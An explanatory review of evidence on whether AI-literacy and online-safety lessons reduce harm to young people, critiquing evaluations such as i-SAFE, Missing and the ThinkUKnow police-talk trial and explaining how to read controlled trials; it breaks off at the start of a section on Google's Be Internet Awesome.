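# Does teaching young people about AI reduce harm? Evidence from evaluations of internet-safety education

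## What AI lessons are meant to prevent, and how to tell whether they do

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them well. Governments, schools and AI companies promote lessons in it partly to prepare pupils for work and partly to protect them. The argument for protection is that pupils who understand a chatbot will trust it less blindly, tell it fewer secrets and spot more fakes.

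Almost no trial has yet measured whether AI lessons reduce harm, but schools have taught two older subjects, online safety and media literacy, for more than twenty years. Online-safety education, which American programmes often call digital citizenship, aims to protect children from harm on the internet. Media literacy is the ability to judge who made a message, why, and whether to trust it. Researchers have compared some of these programmes with control groups and found that they improve knowledge more readily than they change behaviour. These results are the nearest thing to evidence about what AI lessons will do.

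### Who promises protection

The most detailed official programme is an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools from the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They released a draft in May 2025. More than 2,000 people commented on it, as Rowe recounts in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), and the final version came out on 18 June 2026. The framework is not binding. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* defines AI literacy as covering "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes", along with critical judgement of AI's benefits and risks. The framework divides these into 19 competences. The goal in the European Commission's *Building AI literacy for the future* (2026) is for pupils to use AI "responsibly,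 safely and ethically".

Some classroom exercises in the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) aim to prevent identifiable harms. In one, older pupils check AI-written interpretations of a historical event against trusted sources to practise deciding whether to accept, revise or reject AI output. This targets over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. A lesson that teaches only suspicion may well produce under-reliance, which means rejecting an answer that is right. In another exercise, pupils study screenshots of chatbots and look for features that designers may have added to keep people talking, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies.

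The drafters also worry about attachment to chatbots. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion, a chatbot built for personal conversation. It recommends strengthening healthy habits, including critical thinking, to prevent excessive trust in AI and support well-being. *Supporting Young People's Well-Being in an Age of AI* (Finnegan, 2026) adds misinformation, loss of privacy, deepfakes and sexual images made without consent to the harms. Finnegan, who works for CodeAI (formerly Code.org), the non-profit that managed the drafting, argues that understanding AI helps young people make better choices, which in turn support their well-being. Those who know how AI works "are better prepared to make informed decisions" about it, Finnegan writes, and knowing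 its limits helps them "maintain healthy boundaries with technology". A trial could test each step of this argument.

The OECD also runs PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, and has made media and AI literacy the additional subject of the 2029 round. In *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, the first draft of the plan for that test, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) list dangers pupils face online, including cyberbullying, identity theft and online grooming (an adult's manipulation of a minor over the internet for sexual abuse). They call media and AI literacy an "urgent need" given these risks and write that it "empowers users to safeguard their privacy and promote their well-being". They also want continuous monitoring of whether literacy programmes work in the real world. PISA will be slow to help with that, because the field trial is due in 2028 and the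 main survey in 2029, according to The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. PISA also doesn't assign pupils to lessons, so if pupils in a country with many AI lessons score well in 2029, the reason could be the lessons or the country's good schools.

American federal policy promotes AI literacy but does not claim that it protects young people. President Donald Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), aims to promote AI literacy and proficiency in order to develop "an AI-ready workforce" and a new generation of American innovators. No clause concerns safety, harm or protection. The order created a White House task force and a national student contest, the Presidential AI Challenge, with a first round due by about July 2026. The stated purpose on the government's page, *AI education*,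 is for America to "maintain global dominance" in the technology. An evaluator could therefore judge this policy by enrolments and job skills without measuring harm.

Companies make a similar promise. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a service that helps teenagers "learn, think critically, deepen understanding, and use AI with confidence", with "stronger built-in safety protections". These include restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm and on romantic or sexual chats, according to Ortutay's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). OpenAI was still promoting the service in October at a Washington forum on teenagers and AI, which Langreo covered in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (2026).

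ChatGPT for Teens is more a restricted product than a course, which complicates any test of it. If its users came to less harm, the restrictions might be the whole reason, rather than the critical thinking. OpenAI itself does not rely mainly on teaching. It wrote in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility for safe access "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves".

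Critics doubt that the subject is ready for a worldwide test. *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push* (2025), published on AIhub, argues that calls for AI literacy rest on "ill-defined and preliminary concepts". That criticism was based on the draft framework. The final one helps by setting out basic, intermediate and advanced expectations for each competence, but "AI literacy" still covers flattering chatbots, copyright and the electricity use of data centres. Two trials of it could therefore test lessons with almost nothing in common. A researcher who wants to know whether lessons protect young people has to specify the harm first and then decide how directly to measure it.

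### The outcome ladder

An evaluation can measure five outcomes: knowledge, confidence, intentions, behaviour and exposure to harm. These form the outcome ladder, which runs from the outcome furthest from harm to the closest. The examples below come from an imaginary course on chatbots and AI-made images.

| Rung | What an evaluator might want to know | Why the next rung may not move |
|---|---|---|
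| Knowledge | Can pupils explain why a chatbot invents sources? | Pupils who learn how often chatbots err may feel less sure of catching them |
| Confidence | Do pupils feel able to spot a faked image? | Feeling able is no reason to take more care, and may be a reason to take less |
| Intentions | Do pupils say they will check a chatbot's answers? | The occasion comes weeks later, at eleven at night, with homework due |
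| Behaviour | Do pupils check the answers, and keep private photos to themselves? | Harm often depends on someone else: a classmate can make a fake nude from a school portrait |
| Exposure to harm | Has anyone deceived, threatened or exploited them? | |

Unlike knowledge, good intentions and careful behaviour, confidence is useful only when it matches skill. A pupil who leaves a lesson wrongly sure they can spot every fake may be worse off than before.

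Even when a lesson improves knowledge, changes behaviour and reduces harm, the effect gets smaller at each step. Suppose a lesson teaches 30 pupils in every 100 something they didn't know. If a third of them act on it, ten behave differently. If the new behaviour spares one in five of those ten a bad experience, two pupils are safer. Most studies would miss a benefit that small, despite the large gain in knowledge.

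Serious harms are also rare, so studies must be large to show whether lessons reduce them. Suppose 2% of pupils experience a particular harm each year, and lessons cut that to 1.5%, a reduction of a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 11,000 pupils in each group, and more if they assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to measure outcomes short of harm, but they should not report those results as if they had measured harm itself.

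Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Western Sydney University carried out a review for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, of programmes against cyberbullying and grooming. According to the university's *Evaluating Online Safety Education*, few online-safety initiatives draw on current evidence, and even fewer have been evaluated for their effect on children's behaviour.

### Reading a trial: an invented example

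In a hypothetical survey of ten schools with 100 twelve-year-olds each, 20% of the pupils say they gave a password or home address to a chatbot or a stranger in the past month. Five of the schools then teach four lessons on privacy. Six months later, the share in those five schools is 10%.

The share halved in the taught schools, but it also fell in the five schools without lessons, to 15%. Perhaps the pupils grew more careful with age, or a scam was in the news. The schools without lessons are the control group, used to estimate what would have happened in the taught schools anyway. The best estimate of the lessons' effect is therefore five percentage points, not ten. A study that makes this comparison is called a controlled evaluation.

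How the schools were divided into groups matters. If the five taught schools had volunteered, their head teachers may have cared more about online safety from the start, and their pupils might have improved faster even without the lessons. A study that compares groups not formed by chance is called a quasi-experiment. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as family income, but not for those they haven't. If they instead assign schools by drawing lots, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, which statisticians can allow for.

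A cluster randomised trial assigns whole classes or schools at random, because if only half a class took the lessons, the other half would hear about them. This makes the results less precise. Pupils in one school share teachers, friends and fashions, so the hundredth pupil adds less information than the first, and the number of schools can matter more than the number of pupils. If just 2% of the variation in the behaviour is between schools, the 1,000 pupils in the example provide about as much information as 335 chosen one by one. An analyst who ignored the clustering would put the true effect between 1 and 9 percentage points. Accounting for it widens the range to roughly −2 to 12 points, which includes no effect.

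An active control is a comparison group that receives a different lesson instead of none. Suppose the five control schools had four lessons on road safety. Their pupils would also have had visitors, a break from routine and the sense of being in a study, so none of those could explain a difference between the groups. If the control schools used their ordinary online-safety course instead, the trial would test whether the new lessons work better than the old ones. Finding no difference could then mean that both courses work well.

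Outcomes measured on a scale need a different summary. Suppose the pupils also take a 20-point quiz, and the taught group averages 13 while the control group averages 12. Whether one point is a lot depends on how widely pupils' scores vary. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is 4 points, the effect size is the one-point difference divided by 4, or 0.25. Researchers write this as d, or as g when they correct for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.25, the average taught pupil scores higher than about 60% of the control group, where 50% would mean no difference. Effect sizes let readers compare studies that used different quizzes, but reducing exposure to abuse by 0.25 is a very different achievement from raising quiz scores by the same amount.

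For outcomes with a yes or no answer, many studies report an odds ratio. In the taught schools 50 pupils gave away private details and 450 did not, so the odds are 50 to 450, or 0.11. In the control schools the odds are 75 to 425, or 0.18. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.63. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and for a harmful behaviour a value below 1 means it was less common among taught pupils. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of risks, which misleads them badly when the outcome is common. If 80% of taught pupils and 60% of the others would tell an adult about a threat, the odds ratio is 2.7, but the share is only a third higher among taught pupils.

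### When pupils are the only witnesses

The survey in the example relies on pupils to report their own behaviour accurately, as do most real evaluations. Pupils forget what they did, and they know which answers adults like. Lessons make the second problem worse, because teaching pupils about passwords also teaches them what a careful person would say. The taught group's answers can therefore improve while its habits stay the same. A control group does not remove this bias, because only the taught pupils have been shown which answers sound careful.

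With abuse, the error can go in the opposite direction, because many children who are being groomed believe they have found a friend. Suppose that 40 out of 500 pupils in the control schools are groomed and half of them recognise it, so 20 report it in a survey. In the taught schools, the lessons reduce the number groomed to 30, but they also teach pupils to recognise grooming, so 80% of the 30 recognise it and 24 report it. Actual harm has fallen by a quarter, but reported harm has risen by a fifth, so a reader of the survey would conclude that the lessons had increased harm.

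Researchers can improve their survey questions by asking about particular events, such as whether someone the pupil knows only online asked to keep their chats secret, and by avoiding words like "abuse" whose meaning the lessons may have changed. They can also use evidence other than questionnaires. The indicators that the Western Sydney University team collected include reports to online platforms and participants' own stories. Platform reports are ambiguous in the same way as survey answers, though, because a campaign that persuades children to report abuse will raise the count.

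Another approach is to watch what pupils do. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues warn that short test questions can draw answers that "do not necessarily correspond to what students would do", and they plan longer PISA tasks in which pupils work with simulated websites and tools. These tasks come closer than a quiz to measuring behaviour, but a test gives pupils a reason to look for scams that they may not have in everyday life.

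### Two surveys with no comparison

Many of the figures that promoters of online-safety lessons quote come from studies with no control group. Childnet (2014), a British charity that gives internet-safety talks in schools, spoke to almost 15,000 primary-school children in one academic year and surveyed about 250 of them. Of these, 90% agreed that they now felt more confident about what to do if something worried them online, 87% felt more confident about whom to tell, and 93% said they would be more careful about what they shared. Childnet's second aim for the talks was to change behaviour, and it concluded from the 93% figure that "this aim was achieved" with the vast majority.

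On the ladder, these answers measure confidence and intentions. The survey didn't check what the children went on to share. It also asked them to judge their own improvement, which makes any lesson look better, because a child who enjoyed the visit (85% did) is inclined to agree. Some pupils would also have agreed if Childnet had asked them the same questions after a good talk about something else. That share might have been 20% or 70%, and without knowing it we can't tell how much of the 90% is due to what the sessions taught. The survey is decent evidence that children liked the sessions and came away reassured.

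An Australian pilot from 2025 had a much larger dose (the number of sessions and the time they cover). It followed 881 upper-primary pupils and 59 teachers in seven schools for eight weeks, according to The Educator's *How schools can teach digital smarts early*. The Cyber Safety Project, which sells such programmes, supplied the curriculum and ran the study with Pivot, a firm that sells schools tools for measuring teaching. Their headline result was that 93.4% of pupils "adopted safer" online behaviours. *Report reveals new insights into effective online safety education* (Bowman, 2025) refers to "clear evidence" and quotes Pivot's co-founder Cleo Westhorpe: "This pilot proves that we can teach online safety well".

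This claim is about behaviour, which is higher on the ladder than Childnet's claim. But neither published account mentions a comparison group or explains what a pupil had to do to count among the 93.4%. If one improvement on a long list was enough, nearly any class would reach a figure like that over eight weeks. Bowman reports a 30.6% improvement in pupils creating secure passwords, while The Educator's wording could mean that 30.6% of pupils improved. Australia was also preparing to bar under-16s from some social media at the time, and families arguing about the ban may have changed their settings without any help from school.

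The partners could easily have included a comparison group. With seven willing schools, they could have randomly chosen which started first, then surveyed all seven before the others began. Seven schools are too few for a precise answer, but surveys at the waiting schools would have shown how much pupils changed in eight weeks without the curriculum.

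## The first internet-safety courses

About twenty years before the Australian pilot, evaluators in the United States and Canada tested internet-safety courses against comparison groups. Children at the time talked to strangers in open chat rooms and built personal web pages. The courses focused mainly on the danger of an adult posing as a child online to meet a child.

### Predators, viruses and copied CDs

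The fear had some basis. In a national telephone survey of 1,500 American internet users aged 10 to 17, 13% reported an unwanted sexual solicitation in 2005, according to *Interventions to Prevent and Reduce Cyber Abuse of Youth* (Mishna, Cook and colleagues, 2011). For 4%, the solicitor had made contact offline or tried to. Also in 2005, 34% had come across sexual content they did not want to see.

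A 2000 law required American schools that took federal money to adopt policies on pupils' online safety. Schools usually relied on filtering software at first, then added lessons. The most widely taught course in the early evaluations was i-SAFE, from an American non-profit of the same name. Its founder got the idea from public chat rooms where people could ask judges and police officers legal questions, and where children repeatedly asked about their own safety. Congress began funding i-SAFE in 2002. By the 2004–05 school year the course was reaching nearly half a million pupils at about $4 each, according to *I-SAFE Evaluation* (Chibnall, Wallace and colleagues, 2006), which the US Department of Justice funded.

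The course for 10- to 14-year-olds had five lessons: online citizenship, computer security, personal safety, recognising predators, and copyright. Police officers often taught the one on predators. The course could mix topics and activities oddly. In one lesson, 12- and 13-year-olds learned about computer viruses and bullying together, acted out skits on either subject, and wrote compliments about each other.

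A Canadian course called Missing was narrower. Pupils played a computer game as police officers, solving puzzles to find a missing teenager. They saw how a predator had exploited the boy's weaknesses, won his trust and lured him away from home. The game was meant to teach pupils not to give personal details to people they met online, and not to believe everything those people said. Teachers then helped most classes write their own safety rules.

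### Three studies out of 3,029

Mishna, Cook and colleagues (2009) carried out the first systematic review of such courses, gathering the evidence by rules fixed in advance. They wrote the review, *Interventions for Children, Youth, and Parents to Prevent and Reduce Cyber Abuse*, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social programmes. They searched 14 databases, went through six journals by hand, looked for unpublished reports and wrote to ten experts, most of whom knew of nothing relevant.

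To qualify, a study had to test a programme for people aged 5 to 19 or their parents, and compare them with a group that received little or nothing. It also had to measure knowledge or behaviour afterwards and date from the previous ten years. Studies in any language and from any country were eligible. The search found 3,029 studies, of which three qualified.

Many of the rejected evaluations had no control group. They included a Maine study of NetSmartz, another American course, and a study of a school unit in British Columbia. Both studies had reported gains in knowledge.

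| | i-SAFE | Missing | HAHASO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Canada | United States |
| Approximate ages | 10 to 14 | 11 to 13 | 10 to 12 |
| Lessons | Five, of about 40 minutes | Three or four, of 40 to 50 minutes | Five |
| Pupils | 2,099 | 338 | One school; number unclear |
| Comparison group | Mostly similar pupils at other schools | Mostly other classes in the same schools | Other classes in the same school |
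| Last measurement | About nine months after the first | About three weeks | About 90 days |

HAHASO stands for "Help, Assert Yourself, Humor, Avoid, Self-talk, Own it", a list of ways to respond to a bully. A doctoral student taught it to pupils in Connecticut, mainly to address face-to-face bullying, and also asked them about bullying online.

All three studies were quasi-experiments. In the i-SAFE evaluation, for example, the researchers and head teachers chose together which schools would teach the course, partly based on which schools wanted to. None of the studies had an active control group.

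### What moved and what did not

Mishna and colleagues calculated each group's change, in standard deviations, between the first survey and a later one, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the taught group's. Positive numbers in the table mean improvement. The ranges are based on the standard errors (estimates of sampling error) in the review, and would be somewhat wider if they accounted for pupils being taught together in classes.

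| Outcome | Course | Taught | Comparison | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge of internet safety | i-SAFE | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) |
| Knowing how predators might make contact | i-SAFE | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.49) |
| Knowing the law on copying music and games | i-SAFE | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.41 (0.32 to 0.50) |
| Nine risky or improper behaviours | i-SAFE | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) |
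| Joining open chat rooms | Missing | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 (−0.28 to 0.36) |
| Disclosing one's name there | Missing | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.25 (−0.31 to 0.81) |
| Emailing strangers | Missing | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 (−0.26 to 0.40) |
| Cyberbullying | HAHASO | 0.37 | 0.88 | −0.51 (−1.76 to 0.74) |

*The 0.07 for emailing strangers reflects rounding.*

Mishna and colleagues concluded that the courses were associated with greater knowledge of internet safety but not with a significant change in risky behaviour. Later research repeatedly found the same gap, but the results on both knowledge and behaviour need careful interpretation.

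The largest gain, 0.78, counts as confidence rather than knowledge on the outcome ladder. Chibnall and colleagues measured it by asking pupils how much they knew about seven subjects, including plagiarism, moderated chat rooms and internet predators, from "nothing at all" to "a lot". A pupil who has just had a lesson on intellectual property will probably claim to know more about it than one who has never heard the phrase, regardless of how much either could explain.

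Gains were about half as large on the questions with right and wrong answers, closer to 0.4 than to 0.8, and some of those questions rewarded suspicion more than understanding. Pupils scored better on viruses if they denied that it was safe to open an attachment after antivirus software had scanned it. Their "managing risk" scores rose with how likely they thought it was that someone they met online would try to hurt or scare them, with no upper limit on how much fear counted as correct. The copyright questions are a better test of knowledge because the answers don't depend on how frightened the pupil is, and the taught group did learn something about copyright.

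The estimated effect of i-SAFE on behaviour is close to zero and fairly precise. The analysis by Chibnall and colleagues, which accounted for pupils' classes and used all six surveys, also found no significant effect on any of four behaviour scales. One scale measured how often pupils talked to family and friends about online dangers. The review's table appears to have a sign error for this scale. It shows the taught pupils doing worse, but such talk declined in both groups and declined less among the taught pupils.

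The results of the Missing evaluation are harder to interpret. Mishna and colleagues extracted 21 outcomes on what pupils did or expected to do online, and their test found a significant benefit on three: disclosing gender in chat rooms, disclosing age in chat rooms, and posting the name of one's school on a web page. But they divided each difference between the groups by an average of the two groups' standard errors. They should have used the standard error of the difference, which combines both groups' errors and is about 1.4 times as large. With that correction, none of the three benefits is significant, while the i-SAFE knowledge gains remain clearly significant.

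The result on gender would be strange even if it had passed. Taught pupils barely changed (0.07), and the difference arose because untaught pupils became much more willing to disclose their gender (−0.44) within about three weeks. The change in untaught pupils is more likely to be noise than a real increase in risk that the game prevented among taught pupils.

The HAHASO trial provides almost no evidence on whether the course reduced cyberbullying. Cyberbullying fell in both groups, and fell more among pupils who had not had the lessons, but the estimate is so uncertain that the course could have greatly reduced or greatly increased it. The review lists the size of each group as six, which may mean six classes. Larger trials of cyberbullying programmes came later.

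### Could a real effect be hiding?

Chibnall and colleagues attributed the flat result to low base rates, which is only partly convincing. Pupils began with an average score of 1.40 on a behaviour scale where 1 meant "not at all" and 4 meant "a lot", so most had little bad behaviour to give up. But about three-quarters of the taught pupils had done at least one of the nine things in the previous month. The share who reported none of them rose from 26% to 44% over the school year, compared with a rise from 21% to 35% in the comparison group. Without that group, an evaluator could have credited the lessons with the full 18-point improvement, when they account for perhaps four points of it, and possibly none.

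A better version of the objection is that the scale could easily miss a change in rare, risky behaviour. The nine behaviours included opening junk mail, copying a CD for someone and using material in schoolwork without naming the source. Only two involved giving out personal information: telling a friend a password, and giving an email address to someone whom a friend had introduced online. Suppose one pupil in ten had told a friend a password once that month, and the lessons halved that number. The average score would fall by less than 0.006 points, an effect size of about 0.01, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. The i-SAFE evaluation is therefore good evidence that the course did not reduce everyday misbehaviour overall, but it provides little evidence about the rare acts that might put a child in danger.

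Chibnall and colleagues also asked pupils whether someone they knew only online had wanted to keep the friendship secret, meet in person, or get a photo or phone number. These questions come much closer to measuring exposure to harm, but none of the 11 outcome scales used the answers.

The main weakness of the Missing evaluation is its small samples. Some comparisons had as few as 57 taught and 55 untaught pupils, and the result for disclosing one's name is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm. Of the 21 behaviour outcomes, 18 favoured the taught group. These outcomes overlap, since a pupil who gives out an age will often give out a city too, but the pattern is consistent with a modest real effect that the study was too small to confirm. Spillover could also have shrunk the differences, because six of the eight schools had both taught and untaught classes, whose pupils could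 talk to each other. Mishna and colleagues acknowledged that there may have been too little evidence to show an effect.

Longer follow-up did not reveal an effect on behaviour. The Missing evaluation followed pupils for only three weeks, which gave them few occasions to be careful, and habits may take longer to change. But Chibnall and colleagues surveyed pupils for nine months, and the average behaviour score fell by 0.10 points in both groups between the first and last surveys. A follow-up into high school, where risky behaviour may be more common, might still have found an effect. The taught pupils' advantage in recognising predators' methods shrank from 0.40 before the winter break to about 0.24 by the end of the year, while their belief that they knew a lot about internet safety did not decline.

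Outdated measures are a different problem because they reduce the results' relevance today more than their original accuracy. Few pupils now burn CDs or choose a nickname for an open chat room, and many routinely use their real names online. Even in 2003, telling a chat room one's gender was a weak sign of danger. A course could have stopped children from doing so without protecting any of them, or taught them to refuse a secret meeting without changing that habit.

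None of these objections rules out the plainest explanation, that the lessons gave pupils rules without much practice in using them. Chibnall and colleagues cite a British study of 1,369 children aged 9 to 16, who knew the safety guidelines but didn't clearly understand when and how to apply them in a chat room. The i-SAFE lessons were unlikely to fix that, because teachers felt short of time in 72% of them and often lectured instead of running the activities. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire later looked for practice, among other things, in early lesson materials.

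## ThinkUKnow: one police visit to Australian classrooms

ThinkUKnow is an online-safety programme that reaches most of its pupils in a single session. British police launched it in 2006, and the Australian Federal Police later started their own version. In the Australian sessions that researchers tested, uniformed federal officers spent 60 to 90 minutes with pupils, presenting case studies and short videos and taking questions. That is less than half the teaching time of i-SAFE's five lessons, but a single visit is easy to repeat at many schools. Police across Australia gave 2,423 ThinkUKnow talks to 202,000 pupils in one financial year, according to ThinkUKnow Australia's *Outreach Report 2024-2025* (2026).

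### The British pupils who forgot

In Britain the programme belonged to the Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre (CEOP), a police body. CEOP trained teachers, police officers and other professionals, who then showed its videos in assemblies or gave presentations in class. CEOP estimated that 3.6 million children had taken part by September 2009. *Staying Safe Online* (2010), a report by Britain's public-spending auditor, the National Audit Office, praised the programme for reaching so many children on about £670,000 a year. The auditors could not tell whether it was good value as a way of changing behaviour.

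European funding required CEOP to commission an independent evaluation, which Davidson, Martellozzo and Lorenz (2009) published as *Evaluation of CEOP ThinkUKnow Internet Safety Programme*. They had hoped to survey 1,000 pupils, half of whom had received the programme in the past two years. But CEOP's records did not reliably show which schools had received it, and most of the schools they approached refused to take part. They eventually surveyed 1,028 pupils from seven schools and 690 from a market-research panel, all aged 11 to 16, only once.

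Many pupils did not remember the programme. In schools where every pupil had received it within the past two years, 57% said they had, 25% were unsure and 18% said they had not. Some may have forgotten only its name, since pupils in the discussion groups remembered the videos well and could recite the safety rules. But one pupil knew only 100 of their roughly 600 online friends. Others who would never give a stranger their home address had posted photographs of themselves in school uniform, which showed where to find them on school days.

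Davidson and colleagues found no evidence that the programme made pupils less likely to share personal details with strangers or interact with them. Yet 69% of the pupils who remembered the training said it had made them more careful, according to *Exploring Online Safety Knowledge and Evaluating CEOP’s Think U Know Education Programme* (2010), a summary for UKCCIS, the government's internet-safety council. Childnet's 93% came from a similar question, but there was no comparison to check the answers against.

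The comparison is weak because the survey sorted pupils by whether they remembered the programme. Some of those counted as untrained had probably taken part and forgotten, which would hide part of any benefit. The one encouraging difference was that trained pupils were more likely to say they would report a threatening experience online. But the survey worded this answer as "Report it online, e.g. via Think U Know or Childline", and pupils who remembered the programme were bound to find that option more familiar.

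### Ninety minutes apart

*Can a police-delivered intervention improve children's online safety* (Alderman, Ariel and Harinam, 2023) reports a cluster randomised trial in the Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra. The researchers knew which classes had just heard the talk, so they did not have to rely on pupils' memories. Alderman lists an affiliation with the Australian Federal Police, whose programme the trial tested. The pupils' birth years suggest that the trial took place around 2019.

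All the schools had already asked for a police visit. The researchers randomly assigned about 100 classes to fill in an online survey either before the talk (control classes) or after it (taught classes). The two groups answered about 90 minutes apart. Usable answers came from 1,954 pupils: 1,148 in years 5 and 6 (aged roughly 10 to 12) and 806 in years 7 and 8 (roughly 12 to 14).

This design is inexpensive and clever. No school had to go without the talk, over 90% of pupils in each age group responded, and a news story or new app had almost no time to affect only one group. But the control classes had the talk the same day, so the researchers could not compare taught and untaught pupils after that. There was also no active control. The taught pupils had just spent an hour or more with a police officer, while the control pupils had spent that time on ordinary school business.

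The table gives the average of the class averages, with the taught group first. The ranges are calculated from the standard deviations that Alderman and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Years 5–6 | Difference (95% range) | Years 7–8 | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-safety knowledge, % correct | 80.3 v 73.4 | 6.9 (3.0 to 10.8) | 78.5 v 73.5 | 5.0 (1.6 to 8.3) |
| Cyberbullying knowledge, % correct | 73.2 v 65.8 | 7.4 (3.3 to 11.5) | 79.3 v 77.4 | 1.9 (−3.0 to 6.8) |
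| Stated protective behaviour, 1 to 6 | 5.23 v 5.05 | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.30) | 5.04 v 4.94 | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) |
| Likelihood of telling the police, 1 to 7 | 4.89 v 4.20 | 0.70 (0.43 to 0.97) | 4.46 v 4.05 | 0.41 (0.17 to 0.65) |
| Likelihood of telling another adult, 1 to 7 | 6.00 v 6.04 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.13) | 5.52 v 5.40 | 0.12 (−0.13 to 0.37) |

*Some differences reflect rounding.*

### About one more right answer

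Pupils in both age groups learned something about online safety. The younger pupils gained 6.9 percentage points, or about one more correct answer out of 17. The older pupils gained an average of just over half a correct answer out of 12. The researchers based the questions on the programme's own curriculum, and pupils answered them straight after the talk, when they were likely to do best.

The article reports the standard deviations of class averages, which vary much less than individual pupils' scores. Dividing the younger group's gain by these standard deviations gives an effect size of almost 1, which would be very large and could mislead anyone comparing this gain with those of other programmes. If 5 to 10% of the variation in scores were between classes, the effect size for individual pupils would be between 0.3 and 0.4.

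Some of the largest gains were in knowledge of facts, such as whether new accounts are private by default and whether cyberbullying is against the law. Alderman and colleagues report that knowledge of the law rose by more than 40% among the older pupils, and estimate that teaching all such pupils in the territory's public schools would inform another 1,300. This implies a rise of about 22 percentage points. On a seven-question cyberbullying test, that question alone would raise the average score by about three points, more than the whole 1.9-point difference. The older pupils therefore seem to have learned little about cyberbullying beyond the useful fact that it is against the law.

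The talk also warned pupils against harming others, but it made no clear difference to how likely they thought offenders were to get caught, how severe they expected the punishment to be, or how they said they would behave in bullying scenarios. Alderman and colleagues suggested reconsidering those parts of the talk. They had also worried that the programme might backfire, as some police programmes in schools have, but found no sign that it did.

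### What pupils said they would do

The rise in protective behaviour was statistically significant only among the younger pupils. The estimates for the two age groups, 0.18 and 0.10 points, are close and their ranges overlap heavily, so this result does not mean that the talk works better for younger pupils.

Even the younger group's result for protective behaviour is less secure than it looks. Alderman and colleagues tested 11 outcomes for this group, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. They therefore said they would apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.0045. The p value for protective behaviour (the probability of a difference at least this large if the talk had no effect) was 0.009, which misses the stricter threshold. The article labels its p values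 as already corrected, but they match those from ordinary, uncorrected tests. The younger group's gains in knowledge and in willingness to tell the police still easily meet the stricter threshold.

A more basic problem is that nobody measured behaviour. Pupils reported how likely they were to act safely, which counts as an intention on the outcome ladder. Taught pupils answered right after the talk, when they had just heard which answers a police officer would approve of and had not yet had a chance to refuse a stranger's request or change a privacy setting. Even the control pupils averaged 5.05 out of 6, so either they were already very careful or the questions made it easy to sound careful.

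The article sometimes blurs this distinction. Its abstract states that taught pupils "are more likely to report cyber abuse to the police", but the survey shows only that they rated themselves more likely to. Alderman and colleagues do acknowledge that they cannot link the programme to any reduction in abuse, and that changes in intention might not lead to changes in conduct. For future studies, they suggest counting infractions or running "honeypot" experiments, in which researchers set a harmless trap online and see who falls for it. Such a trap would be a far better test than a questionnaire, though parents might reasonably object to researchers posing as strangers to their children.

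Later in 2023 the programme won a bronze prize at the Australian Crime and Violence Prevention Awards (Australian Institute of Criminology, *ThinkUKnow Australia is recognised for its success in educating the community*, 2023). The trial gives some support for the claim that the programme succeeded in educating the community, but it has no data on crime.

### The officer in the room

The increase in willingness to tell the police is the largest and most consistent change outside the knowledge tests. Alderman and colleagues suspect that it "may be an artificial effect". Pupils may have been responding more to the officers they had just met than to what the officers taught, and their willingness may fade by the end of term. Younger pupils' general view of the police also improved slightly, from 3.99 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, which fits this explanation.

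The results for other adults suggest the same conclusion. If the talk had persuaded pupils to seek help in general, they should also have become more willing to tell a parent or teacher. The younger pupils had little room to improve, since the control group already averaged 6.04 out of 7. The older pupils had more room, at 5.40, but still showed no clear change.

The content of the talk may also have contributed. Learning that cyberbullying can be a crime gives pupils a new reason to report it to the police, but no new reason to tell their mothers. The trial can't separate these explanations, because every taught class got both the officer and the lesson. Researchers could separate them by having teachers give the same lesson in some classes and officers talk about road safety in others.

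Even if the officers' presence did produce the result, the effect could be worthwhile, provided it lasts. ThinkUKnow Australia's *Our program* lists building "positive engagement between children, young people and police" as one purpose of the school visits. The 2024–25 outreach report quotes a Queensland officer who says he or she has had "a number of students come forward" to report exploitation as a direct result of the talks. Reporting exploitation is a much bigger step than answering a survey question, and it may stop the abuse. But we can't tell from one officer's recollection how often this happens, or how many of those children would have told someone anyway. Police could find out by visiting schools in random order and comparing the reports from schools already visited with those from schools still waiting.

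Any new trial would test a different talk from the one already evaluated. State and territory police now give the talk, which lasts about 45 minutes plus questions, according to ThinkUKnow Australia's *Frequently asked questions*. It covers only sexual exploitation, including grooming, sexual extortion and intimate images that children make of themselves. The programme no longer covers cyberbullying or general online safety, the two subjects on which the trial found clear gains in knowledge. The trial subject closest to today's talk was the abuse of intimate images, which the researchers tested only in years 7 and 8. Pupils who had the talk got 83.3% of those questions right, compared with 79.6% for control pupils, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

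## Be Internet Awesome: Google's five lessons in American schools

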